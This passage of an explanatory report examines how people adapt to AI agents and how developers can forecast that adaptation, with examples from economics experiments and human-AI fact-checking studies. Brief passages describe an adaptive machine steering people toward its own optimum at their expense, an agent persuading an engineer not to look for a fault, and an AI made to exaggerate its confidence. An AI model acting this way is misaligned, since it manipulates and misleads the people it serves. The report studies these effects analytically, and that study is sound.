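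They later used this mixture to predict how 4,500 people would play 1,500 new games. On average, it assigned people's choices about 1.5 times the probability that the same language model did without special instructions, and 1.4 times the probability that a standard game-theoretic solution did. When the instructions were based on historical figures or personality types, the model sometimes matched people's play in one version of the original game but not in others.

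Depth of reasoning works here much like a structural parameter, since the researchers estimated it in one setting and found that it helped in others. However, each person played one game once, just after reading its rules, so the result covers people's first response to an announced rule, as in the experiment with recruiters, and not habits that change over months.

Horton and colleagues also simulated a change of policy. A simulated employer chooses between a dishwasher with a year's experience, who asks for $12 to $17 an hour, and one with none, who asks for $13. A minimum wage then raises any lower request to $15. Across 43 language models, the minimum wage led simulated employers to hire more experienced workers, as one had in an experiment with real employers.

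But the simulated employers didn't know that there was a minimum wage, and saw only what each applicant was asking for. With the minimum in place, the experienced applicant costs no more than the less experienced one in four of the six cases rather than two, so an employer with a fixed preference for experience will hire her more often without adapting its policy. The size of this reaction also depended on the prompt's wording. Experience increased by about one month on average, or three if the prompt mentioned that $12 was the typical wage.

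Other experiments by Horton and colleagues show that language models can respond sensibly without responding as people do. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning or losing money and undervalue large ones. The more capable models often valued these gambles at their average payoff instead, unless the prompt described them as very bad at maths. People also tend to favour whichever option they are told is the current arrangement. Some models did so strongly and others barely at all.

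Both tendencies could affect how people adapt to an agent. An engineer who overestimates the danger of rare errors may keep checking long after it is no longer worth her time, and one who favours existing arrangements will be slow to change her routine. Developers who use language models to forecast when engineers will start to skim might get a different answer from each model.

### Simulated actors that learn

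Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, claim more boldly that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique". They simulate workers who gather materials, trade and build houses, and a government that sets income tax. The workers learn by trial and error to earn as much as they can for as little labour as possible, and the government learns to raise overall welfare. Tax rates are highly random early in training, so that the workers learn to respond to a wide range of rates before the government starts to optimise them.

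The workers therefore learn the whole function *h*(*a*), where *a* is now a tax schedule instead of an agent, and the government can search for the schedule *b* with the highest *V*(*b*, *h*(*b*)). A developer choosing between agents would like to do the same. In one simulated world with four workers, welfare was 8% higher under the taxes the government learned than under a leading formula from tax theory, even though the workers found ways to owe less.

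The claim is correct within the simulated economy, because the workers' decision rules change with the policy. Whether it holds for real people depends on what the simulation keeps fixed. Zheng and colleagues assumed a formula for how workers weigh income against labour, rather than estimating it for the people whose behaviour they want to forecast, and they considered only rational behaviour. They warn against applying their conclusions to any real economy. *ADAGE*, which extends their approach, claims only that adaptive behaviour "helps mitigate" the critique.

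The earlier example of the reviewing engineer shows how much can depend on the assumed formula. There, catching a share *e* of the errors takes effort *e*²/2. Suppose a second simulation uses 0.39*e*⁴ instead, so that light checking takes almost no effort but the effort rises steeply as she tries to catch everything. Both simulated engineers catch 80% of the errors of an agent that errs 40% of the time, so we can't distinguish them using records from that agent. Both also re-optimise fully when the error rate falls to 20%.

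| Assumed cost of checking | Share caught, old agent | Share caught, new agent | Outputs left wrong, old agent | Outputs left wrong, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*²/2 | 80% | 40% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.39*e*⁴ | 80% | 64% | 8% | 7.3% |

A developer who used the first simulation would keep the old agent, and one who used the second would release the new one. Both simulated engineers adapt, so including adaptation is no reason to trust a simulation's forecast. To choose between the simulations, the developer needs evidence of how much time and effort checking takes real engineers, which researchers can estimate from experiments.

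## What can a structural model of the partner predict?

With an estimate of what checking costs a real engineer, a developer can calculate how she would behave with an agent that no engineer has used. The recipe has five steps:

1. State what the partner wants, what she knows about the agent, and what her actions cost her.
2. Vary her incentives, ideally at random, and estimate the unknown quantities from her responses.
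3. Calculate *h*(*b*), the policy that would serve her best with an undeployed agent *b*.
4. Calculate *V*(*b*, *h*(*b*)), the adapted-partner score.
5. Check the forecast against behaviour under a rule or an agent that played no part in the estimation.

Suppose that each error the engineer misses causes her *k* units of trouble. She checks until the marginal effort of catching more errors equals *kq*, where *q* is the agent's error rate. With *k* = 2 and the old agent's 40% error rate, she catches 80% of errors under both of the effort formulas compared above. Suppose the company then takes on half of the clean-up work for a random group of engineers, which lowers *k* to 1. If catching a share *e* of errors takes *e*²/2 units of effort, they will catch 40% of errors, and if it takes 0.39*e*⁴, they will catch 64%. The trial can therefore distinguish the two formulas without involving the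 new agent.

The model forecasts the same two figures for the new agent, because halving the error rate lowers *kq* by the same amount as halving the trouble. But this relies on the first step, which assumes that she knows the error rate. She would hear about a change in her clean-up duties straight away, but might take months to notice that the agent had improved. Testing a different agent would therefore check the model's assumptions about her beliefs as well as the cost formula, whereas testing a third value of *k* would check only the formula. Even with a different agent, several combinations of goals and costs might still fit equally well.

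### A railway that had not opened

Economists have occasionally made forecasts of this kind and then waited to see what happened. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) describes his attempt in the early 1970s to predict how many commuters would use BART, the railway then being built around San Francisco.

Planners at the time mostly used *gravity models*, which assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the time or cost of the journey. These models had little to say about a new kind of transport. McFadden instead modelled each traveller's choice. In his approach, a traveller gives every option a score, *v*, which depends on such things as its price, its waiting time and the walk to the stop. Tastes also vary in ways that the researcher can't see, so the model gives only the probability of each choice:

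probability of choosing option *j* = *e*^(*v*ⱼ) / (sum of *e*^*v* over all the options)

Suppose a commuter's scores are 1 for driving and 0 for the bus, so she drives with probability 73% and takes the bus with probability 27%. If a planned train's fare and travel time give it a score of −0.5, the model forecasts 14% for the train, 63% for driving and 23% for the bus. As in Marschak's argument about a new tax, the researcher can make this forecast before anyone has ridden the train, because the choices people already make are enough to estimate how they weigh time and money.

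McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART opened and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when it was running.

| Journeys to work | Forecast | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. According to McFadden, it was based very loosely on gravity models and included some boosterism, which makes it a weak benchmark for his own forecast. His was almost exact for BART but much less accurate for driving alone.

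McFadden also admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much car and bus access to stations mattered. A planner using the model to choose between feeder buses and more trains could have chosen badly, even though the forecast total was almost perfect. The formula may have contributed to the error for buses. It implies that a new option takes riders from each commuter's other options in proportion to their probabilities, so it will forecast too many bus riders if the train mainly attracts people who used to take the bus.

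Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families to keep their children in school, and the government introduced it first in randomly chosen villages. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006), Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used this experiment to check forecasts from a model of parents' decisions about schooling and family size. They fitted the model without data on families who had received the subsidy. They could still forecast its effect because children's wages varied, and a subsidy for attendance reduces the income a family loses by choosing school, much as a lower child wage would. The forecasts broadly tracked the effects that the experiment found.

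### An app that guesses who you are

The closest precedent for an AI agent is an experiment in Kenya, where the partners were the people an algorithm judged. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, describe their method as a machine-learning interpretation of Lucas's critique. They modelled their experiment on Kenyan lenders that use records of phone use to decide who gets a loan. Borrowers therefore have a reason to change how they use their phones. In one case the researchers cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and then took $30,000 in a day.

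The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of how they used their phones. Each week the app offered a "challenge". In control weeks, people received a fixed payment, so they had no incentive to change how they used their phones. In other weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.

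These random offers carry out the second step of the recipe. For a single behaviour, such as the number of texts sent in a week, the model says that a person picks *x* to maximise

*α* + *βx* − (*c*/2)(*x* − *x*₀)²

Here *α* is a fixed payment, *β* is the payment per text, *x*₀ is the number she would naturally send, and *c* measures how costly it is for her to depart from that number. Her best choice is

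*x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*

The estimated *c* was about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so an offer of one cent each would lead a typical person to send 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. Receiving calls was harder to change than making them, since it depends on other people. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, which supported the shape of the cost formula, although people seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards.

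#### The estimator

Suppose that *y* is the payment a person ought to get, given her actual income. A standard method looks at behaviour in control weeks and picks *α* and *β* to minimise the average of

(*y* − *α* − *βx*₀)²

The structural method instead minimises the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x*₀ + *β*/*c*))²

In the second expression, *β* is both the rule's weight on texts and the incentive that changes how many texts people send. When the rule uses several behaviours, *β* becomes a list of weights and *c* a matrix, but the same reasoning applies.

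If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the rule could subtract that amount from *α* and predict as well as before. It predicts worse because people change by different amounts. Someone may send few texts because she has a high income or because she finds it easy to cut down, and the rule can't distinguish the two cases.

A made-up example shows how the estimator deals with this. Let *y* equal *x*₀ plus some unpredictable noise. Let *x*₀ have a variance of 1 and let people's responsiveness, 1/*c*, have a variance of 2, with no relation between them. Once *α* has absorbed the average change, the avoidable error is

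(1 − *β*)² + 2*β*⁴

The first term is the information lost by giving the behaviour too little weight, and the second is the noise from some people changing more than others. The standard method sets *β* = 1, with a predicted avoidable error of 0 and an actual one of 2. This is worse than ignoring behaviour altogether, which gives an error of 1. The structural method sets *β* = 0.5, which gives an error of 0.375. Retraining after each round of adaptation would settle at *β* = 0.59, with an error of 0.41. This point is stable but not optimal, for the same reason as with the confirmation agent.

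A behaviour that people can easily change may still deserve weight. If people with high incomes find it easier to change, the change is informative about income, and the estimator can use it.

#### Testing the rules

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it classified the user as, for example, a high earner. Some people faced a standard rule, fitted by LASSO, a common method that keeps only the most useful predictors, and others faced a structural one. The researchers also randomized who saw the rule. Those who did got the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders.

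The standard rule for income added 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and added a little for each text received. The structural rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction per text to 0.11 cents, and added a deduction of 0.12 cents for evening texts, which were harder for people to change.

The table gives the typical error in the payments, in dollars, pooled over all the characteristics that the app tried to guess.

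| | Standard rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast if behaviour stays the same | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Structural model's forecast, rule disclosed | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error, rule secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When disclosed, the structural rule had an error 9.3% higher than that of the standard rule kept secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, put this figure at about 8% against the same baseline. Disclosing the structural rule raised its own error by 11%.

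The advantage of the structural rule under disclosure was statistically significant across all characteristics (p = 0.021), but not for income alone (p = 0.495). Its size may not carry over to other cases, because Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) favoured characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules (online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). Phone use also explained less than 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores, so even without adaptation, a rule for either would do little better than paying everyone the same.

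#### The right ranking but the wrong level

The forecast that held behaviour fixed slightly favoured the standard rule, which did worse once people knew how it worked. The structural model ranked the two rules correctly, and its forecast for its own rule was close, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13.

However, the model greatly exaggerated the damage to the standard rule. It predicted an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64, and the forecast that ignored adaptation was much closer. The structural rule's advantage was $0.51 rather than the predicted $3.76. One possible reason is that the app never paid more than 1,000 shillings, while the model lets rewards grow without limit. A developer with a similar model could reasonably use it to choose between two agents, but not to decide whether the better one is worth an extra dollar per user.

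Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, rather than by predicting exactly how much manipulation will occur. The cost estimates may therefore not need to be very precise. In a simulation in the 2020 version, they doubled the estimated costs and ignored the links between behaviours. The resulting rule had an average squared error of 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a rule based on the true costs and about 3,960 for the standard rule. Two rounds of retraining reduced the error to 2.5. Two rounds starting from the standard rule reduced it only to 8.4, and the error after the first round was 626. A rough structural model can therefore be a good starting point for the release-and-re-test approach, which on its own produces some very bad early versions.

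The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). For income, a rule based on the guesses still captured about four fifths of the improvement that the model predicted from the measured costs, but for intelligence it gave no improvement. These results are forecasts from the same model that exaggerated the gains, and the app never used either rule.

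Differences between people mattered as much in the experiment as they do in the made-up example. One setting in the model controls how much of the unexplained variation in responses counts as real differences in how easily people change. When Björkegren and colleagues set it to zero, the model ranked disclosed rules no better than a forecast without adaptation. They chose the setting before this stage, then monitored how well it fitted the results and changed it in only one week. They later picked a new value that reproduced the rules they had used. The check on the forecasts is therefore not entirely independent of the data.

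The model's success also depended on people knowing the rule. When the app disclosed it, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39% when the rule was secret. Forecasts that assumed no adaptation did well for secret rules. This agrees with Lucas's view that people's responses are predictable only when they understand the policy. Each challenge lasted just under a week, so the experiment measured a quick response to an announced rule. A model of the reviewing engineer would also need to include how she learns what the agent is like.

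### Games against adaptive machines

In Kenya, people adapted to a rule that stayed fixed for the week. Many AI agents adapt too, because they learn from their users. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, ran three experiments with 20 people each to see what behavior people and machines settle into when both adapt.

Each participant moved a mouse or a finger on a touchscreen, which set a number *h*. A machine set another number *m*, which the participant couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed her cost, which depended on both numbers, and her instructions were to make the bar as small as possible. The machine's own cost was

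*m*²/2 − *hm* + *h*²

For any given *h*, this is lowest when *m* = *h*. The machine would like both numbers to be zero.

To see how the machine's way of adapting affects the result, suppose the person's cost is (*h* − 2)²/2 + *hm*, a made-up formula that is simpler than the one in the experiments.

| How the machine behaves | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts slowly towards *m* = *h* | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
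| Matches her at once, *m* = *h* | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| Follows *m* = 1.67*h* | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.15 |

With a slow machine, *m* hardly changes while she searches for the best *h*, so she treats *m* as fixed. She and the machine end up at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither can gain by changing their own number alone. When the machine matches her immediately, she finds that raising *h* also raises *m*, and she settles on a lower *h*. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one side moves first and takes the other's response into account.

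In the first experiment, the machine adjusted *m* at seven different speeds. At the slowest speed, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash equilibrium and clearly different from the Stackelberg one. At the fastest speed it was the other way round, and people did better.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person's number depended on the machine's, chose its best rule given that estimate, and repeated the process. Theory predicts that the process ends when each side is right about the other's rule and responds to it in the best way. The rules moved significantly towards that point, but the numbers the two sides chose did not. Any gain went to the people, at the machine's expense. The procedure resembles repeated re-testing, since each round fits the machine to the person's current policy.

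The machine in the third experiment followed a rule of the form *m* = *Lh*. It tried two values of *L*, waited for the person to respond to each, compared its own costs and moved *L* in the direction that lowered them. Over ten rounds, this brought its cost to a level statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, while the person's cost rose. The machine in the made-up example can do no better than the last row of the table, but Chasnov and colleagues chose costs that let their machine reach its own optimum. The people still responded as well as they could to the rule they faced.

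With only 20 people in each experiment, a result could differ considerably from the prediction without the difference being statistically significant. The final values of *L* also differed significantly from the predicted one. But the overall pattern is good evidence that people can find their best response to a machine without being told its rule, at least when they see the consequences of every movement immediately.

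The experiments show much less about whether a developer could forecast that response in practice, because Chasnov and colleagues prescribed what the participants were to minimise. They had written the formula behind the bar on the screen, so they could solve for the equilibrium in advance. They tested the part of the recipe that calculates the best response, but did not have to discover what people wanted. Björkegren and colleagues set the rewards but had to estimate how hard it was for people to change their behaviour, and McFadden had to estimate how commuters weighed every factor in their choice. A developer modelling reviewing engineers is closer to McFadden's position, because she does not know in advance what they are trying to minimise.

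The machine in the third experiment had no model of the person's goals either. It steered her to its own optimum by comparing its results under slightly different rules. A developer who repeatedly adjusts an agent based on its performance after users have adapted could shift users' habits in the same way, without intending to or noticing. This may be helpful if the developer's goals match the users'. Chasnov and colleagues suggest using such methods in devices that assist movement, but warn that the methods may need to be restricted where the goals conflict. Trial and error can't replace a forecast, though, because the machine had to use each rule on a person before it could learn how she would respond.

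## Can adaptation be predicted without a full model of the partner?

The forecasts for the reviewing engineer depended on a formula for how much effort checking takes her, and two formulas that fitted the same records led to opposite recommendations about the new agent. To predict how many errors will reach customers, though, the company may only need to know how much her checking changes when the risk of an error changes. Marschak similarly advised economists to estimate only what their question requires, which Heckman calls *Marschak's maxim*.

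Economists often follow the maxim by looking for a *sufficient statistic*, an estimated quantity that is enough to predict a policy's effect without the full structural model. Raj Chetty named the approach in 2009 (Kleven 2020, *Sufficient Statistics Revisited*). The standard example is a small change in a tax. People change their behavior in response, but by the envelope theorem this hardly affects their own welfare, so the change in economic efficiency equals the tax revenue that the government gains or loses because of their response. An economist can calculate this from how strongly people respond, without knowing why they do.

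### How strongly does checking respond?

For the engineer, the useful quantity is *η*, the percentage change in her catch rate when the agent's error rate changes by 1%. If she catches a share *e* of the errors, a small change in the error rate changes the share of outputs left wrong by

1 − *e*(1 + *η*)

times as much. When she catches 80%, this is negative for any *η* above 0.25, and a slightly better agent then leaves more outputs wrong. The cost formula *e*²/2 implies that *η* is 1, and 0.39*e*⁴ implies that it is ⅓. A company that had measured *η* would therefore know that a small upgrade would backfire under either formula.

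Halving the error rate is not a small change, however, and extending the same calculation in a straight line gives bad forecasts.

| Cost of checking | *η* | Outputs left wrong, straight-line forecast | Outputs left wrong, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*²/2 | 1 | 20% | 12% |
| 0.39*e*⁴ | ⅓ | 9.3% | 7.3% |

In the second row the forecast has the wrong sign, since the old agent left 8% of outputs wrong. The company could get both rows right by assuming that *η* is the same at every error rate, but that amounts to choosing a family of cost formulas. Kleven makes this criticism of the whole approach. Simple versions rely on changes being small or on hidden assumptions about preferences, and the versions that economists can estimate "are in fact structural approaches". For a large reform, economists would also have to estimate how the response changes, and Kleven doubts that they could agree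 on that when they still disagree about its present size.

### Forecasting a new interest-rate rule

In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) study Lucas's original problem, how a new policy rule affects a whole economy. They prove that in a broad class of macroeconomic models, people's measured responses to a central bank's past departures from its rule are enough to forecast the effects of a different rule.

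Some departures are surprises that take effect at once, while others are news of a later change, such as an announcement today that interest rates will rise next year. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a surprise one-point rise lowers this year's output by 0.4%, and that news of a one-point rise next year lowers this year's output by 0.2%. If a new rule would raise rates by one point this year and half a point next year, output this year falls by 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5%. An older method by Sims and Zha treats each year's rate under the new rule as a fresh surprise. It makes the mistake Lucas described by assuming that nobody anticipates next year's rise, and so forecasts a fall of only 0.4% this year.

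McKay and Wolf's result requires people to care only about the path of interest rates they expect, not about the rule behind it. This condition fails when people have to use the policy maker's actions to infer something they can't observe. Lucas's sellers, who had to guess the general price level, were in this position, and so is an engineer who judges an agent's reliability by the code changes it sends her. The result also requires effects to be proportional to the size of the change, which makes the method less suitable for a permanent shift such as a higher inflation target.

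In principle, the method also needs a separately measured departure for every future period. McKay and Wolf had two, one short-lived and one more gradual. With these they could closely approximate several rules, including one that targets total spending in the economy, but not one that fixes the interest rate. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, conclude that the existing evidence can support forecasts about near-term policy, but that extrapolating from it to more persistent changes requires a structural model. A developer is usually in the second situation, because a new agent is a lasting change.

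### A curve for people's accuracy

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, look for a sufficient statistic for people who work with an AI. They consider yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability *x* that it is, and this probability is *calibrated*, meaning that 70% of the statements rated at 0.7 really are true. Their statistic is a curve, *V*(*x*), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing *x*. (It is separate from *V*(*a*, *h*), the performance of an agent.)

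To see how such a curve could forecast adaptation, suppose that the engineer's old agent labels each code change with its chance of being faulty. The labels average 40%, but some are 20%. If she believes the labels, she catches 40% of the errors in the changes labeled 20%, so 12% of those changes are still wrong after her review. The company's test of the new agent missed this figure, but the company could have found it in its records of the old agent by using differences between cases in place of differences between agents.

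This works only if she treats a 20% risk from a poor agent the same as a 20% risk from a good one. Agarwal and colleagues make an equivalent assumption, that a person's accuracy depends on the AI's message only through the probability it conveys. Neither the wording nor the mix of cases behind the number can make a difference. A message of 0.7 must lead to the same accuracy whether the AI rated every such statement at 0.7 or rated half of them at 0.5 and half at 0.9. *V* is then policy-invariant, since it stays the same whichever messages the designer sends.

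The assumption requires people's responses to depend on *x* alone, but it allows those responses to be flawed. People may try less hard when the AI sounds sure, or give its advice too little weight, and *V* measures how accurate they end up being. Their goals can also differ from the designer's.

It generally fails when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. In the extreme case, she knows everything the AI knows. If the AI rates a statement at 0.5, she doesn't know either and is right half the time. But a message of 0.5 could also cover an equal mix of statements the AI is certain are true and statements it is certain are false. She would know which were which and get them all right, so *V*(0.5) would have to be both 0.5 and 1. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models this overlap and considers people who mistakenly treat the AI's advice as independent of what they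 already know.

### When should the AI decide alone?

An AI that decides alone picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}. A person who decides after seeing *x* is right with probability *V*(*x*). To get the most correct answers, the designer should let the AI decide whenever

max{*x*, 1 − *x*} > *V*(*x*)

and leave the case to the person otherwise. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. So in this framework the AI should decide alone only where people make poor use of what it has told them.

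The shape of the curve also determines what to show people when they make the decision. If *V* is convex, meaning that its average at any two points is at least as high as its value midway between them, showing people the AI's exact assessment is best.

Suppose half of the new agent's changes have a 10% chance of being faulty and half have a 30% chance. If the engineer knows only the 20% average, 12% of outputs are left wrong. If a label on each change tells her which half it belongs to, she checks the riskier ones harder. Then 8% of outputs in the safer half and 12% in the riskier half are left wrong, or 10% overall, even though the agent is the same.

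*V* need not be convex. If people sharply reduce their effort once the AI seems fairly confident, as Dell'Acqua suspected recruiters did, it may be better to withhold some of the AI's information.

### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in July 2024. They recruited 1,501 Americans online, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, without web access, supplied the probabilities, which the researchers then calibrated. Participants could search the web and saw the correct answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for every correct classification, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning an extra $20.

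Participants were right 73.5% of the time, barely more than the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI on some statements and much worse on others. When the AI rated a statement at 0.5, people classified it correctly 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to follow it. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 0.5, but still gave its advice too little weight. Researchers dispute why people under-use advice from an AI, but the design rule doesn't depend on the reason.

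The estimated curve was roughly convex, so the best design shows people the AI's assessment in every case they decide. Under this design, the AI decides alone when its assessment is below about 0.33 or above about 0.69.

For the second stage, the researchers chose to test this design and four others. They registered the choice in an August 2024 amendment to their plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*. In September, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each design.

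| Design | Forecast accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its assessment of the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of assessment | 73.2% | 72.5% |
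| People decide everything without an assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five forecasts were within 1.6 percentage points. Only the designs in the third and fourth rows came out in the wrong order, and the difference between them was well within chance.

Some of these rows test the method harder than others. The third row repeats the first stage with different people, so it tests only whether the new group behaves like the old one. In the top two rows, the AI decides more than half of the statements, and its accuracy on those is calculated without involving people. An error in forecasting people's accuracy on the rest therefore shrinks by more than half in the overall accuracy.

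The three-level design is a better test because participants saw an average probability for a group of statements instead of an exact one for each. For the group the AI rated most likely to be false, the curve predicted 73% accuracy, and people achieved 73%. For the group it rated most likely to be true, the curve predicted 79%, and people achieved 78%. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what a designer would predict by assuming that people judge these statements as accurately as they do without help. Those predictions were 61% and 74%, so ignoring people's response to the AI would have produced much larger errors.

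The clearest failure is in the last row. The curve forecast that the AI's assessments would improve people's performance by 6.2 points, but the actual benefit was 3.5. People did better than forecast without the assessments and slightly worse than forecast with them. Each error is small, but they add up when calculating the benefit, which a designer deciding whether to provide the assessments would care about. Even when the researchers re-estimated the curve from the second group's own answers, the forecast benefit was 5.5 points.

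They suspect that statements which are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people. About 65% of the statements in the experiment were true, so the forecast for people without help used *V*(0.65), which comes from statements the AI was fairly unsure about. But people without help judged every kind of statement, including the easy ones. The invariance assumption rules out any overlap between what is easy for the AI and what is easy for people, though the overlap seems to have been modest. If people and the AI had relied on exactly the same evidence, people without help would have been right 73.5% of the time instead of 68.9%.

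A joint test rejects the hypothesis that all five forecasts from the first stage were exactly right (p = 0.01). Agarwal and colleagues argue that the design identified as best probably still is, because showing people the AI's assessment remains optimal under a weaker assumption that their data don't contradict. The evidence supports using the curve to choose a design more strongly than using it to decide how much the AI's advice is worth.

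### A forecast for a model that nobody used

The August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* forecasts what would happen if participants worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model than GPT-4o, with web access. Without recruiting anyone new, the researchers asked Sol to rate 5,000 of the statements, calibrated its answers, and combined these with the curve from 2024. In effect, they forecast an adapted-partner score for an agent that no participant had used.

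| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's assessment | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division between people and AI | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The forecast is that people would still decide roughly one statement in seven but would add almost nothing to overall accuracy, because they would be only slightly better than Sol on most of those statements. Letting them decide every statement would make accuracy more than three points lower than using Sol alone.

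This forecast is untested because no participant has worked with Sol. In the second stage, the researchers changed what people saw of one AI's assessments. Here they change the AI, so they have to assume that a rating of 0.5 from Sol leads to the same accuracy as a rating of 0.5 from GPT-4o.

One reason to doubt this is that GPT-4o couldn't search the web, and participants said they had used outside sources for 64% of statements. Some of their advantage when GPT-4o was unsure presumably came from looking things up. If Sol has already searched and is still unsure, a person who runs the same search may find nothing more, and *V*(0.5) could be close to 0.5 instead of 0.62.

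The forecast's conclusion that people would add little looks fairly safe from this problem, but the one-in-seven share does not. If people turned out to be no better than Sol on the statements left to them, the best division would leave them none, but accuracy would fall by less than half a point.

The forecast of 83.0% is harder to judge because it assumes that people would overrule a confident Sol as often as they overruled a confident GPT-4o. They might trust Sol more if they saw that it was confident much more often and usually right.

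The accuracy figures also depend on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. In the experiment, they used the likelihoods that GPT-4o assigned to the words "true" and "false". This is difficult with newer reasoning models, so they asked Sol to state a probability, and its answers often seemed rounded. When they asked GPT-4o to state a probability too, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%. Of 20 supposed errors that the researchers checked by hand, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the database, so Sol's accuracy is probably higher than the measured 86.4%.

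### Conversations and open-ended work

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI gave one number and the person gave one answer. People could not tell the AI what they had found. This restriction seems to have reduced fact-checking accuracy very little. A statistical rule that combined people's answers with the AI's assessments was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best design the researchers tested. They leave longer exchanges to future work, partly because people might exaggerate what they know to influence the AI.

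An engineer can ask a coding agent why it changed a function, and what she learns depends on the agent. Two agents that report the same risk of error may explain their changes very differently, and one may help her find the fault while the other persuades her not to look. A curve that predicts her response from the stated risk alone would make the same prediction for both agents.

The method extends to questions with more than two answers, but it quickly needs more data. With three possible answers, *V* depends on two probabilities, and with ten it depends on nine. The company can't list every possible code change, but it could ask whether a given change is faulty. That would cover the engineer's decision to approve or reject the change, but not what she does after rejecting it or which tasks she gives the agent.

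The engineer's choice of tasks matters because the forecast for a new agent combines the curve with the mix of probabilities the agent reports. In the experiment, the researchers drew the statements at random, and a better AI only became more certain about them. If the engineer finds that an agent is good at routine work, she may start giving it harder jobs, and its stated risks could then stay as high as before. The company would need to forecast that shift to harder jobs separately.

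### Learning over months

Participants typically worked with the AI for less than an hour in a first-stage session, and their habits changed even in that time. In the second stage, those who began with the AI's full assessments spent about 58 seconds on each statement, while the average for that design over the whole session was 45 seconds. Accuracy was about 72% in both cases. People could speed up this much without becoming less accurate, which is reassuring, but a session is far too short to show whether the curve would hold for a year.

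The researchers' calculations show how a short test could mislead. Since people give a confident AI too little weight, a designer might make it exaggerate its confidence. The most effective exaggeration would be to report certainty that a statement is true whenever the real probability is at least 75%, and certainty that it is false whenever that probability is 32% or less. If people responded to these reports as they do to honest ones, their accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 74.7%. Once they learned what the reports meant, it would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration hides information they could have used.

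Honest reports avoid that problem, but people may still change how they use them. With months of feedback, people might learn to follow the AI when it is confident, which would raise *V* at both ends and weaken the case for letting it decide alone. They might also get out of practice at checking, which would lower the curve in the middle. The experiment doesn't indicate which is more likely.

A company could watch for such changes by re-estimating the curve from its ordinary records, provided that people see the AI's assessments and the company eventually learns which answers were right. But once the AI decides the confident cases alone, the company gets no new records of how people would handle them. To notice if people got better at using confident advice, it would have to keep sending them a small random share of those cases.

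## Can the partner's goals and costs be recovered from behaviour?

Where a curve of people's accuracy is not enough, as in open-ended work, a developer still needs a model of the partner's goals and the cost of her effort. The evidence comes mostly from her behaviour, which may have several explanations.

Suppose a company has watched the reviewing engineer work with only one agent, which errs 40% of the time, and she catches 80% of its errors. At least three models fit this behaviour. She may catch 80% out of habit, whatever the agent does. Or she may weigh the trouble that missed errors cause her against the effort of catching them, which could be *e*²/2, as in the original example, or 1.25*e*³/3.

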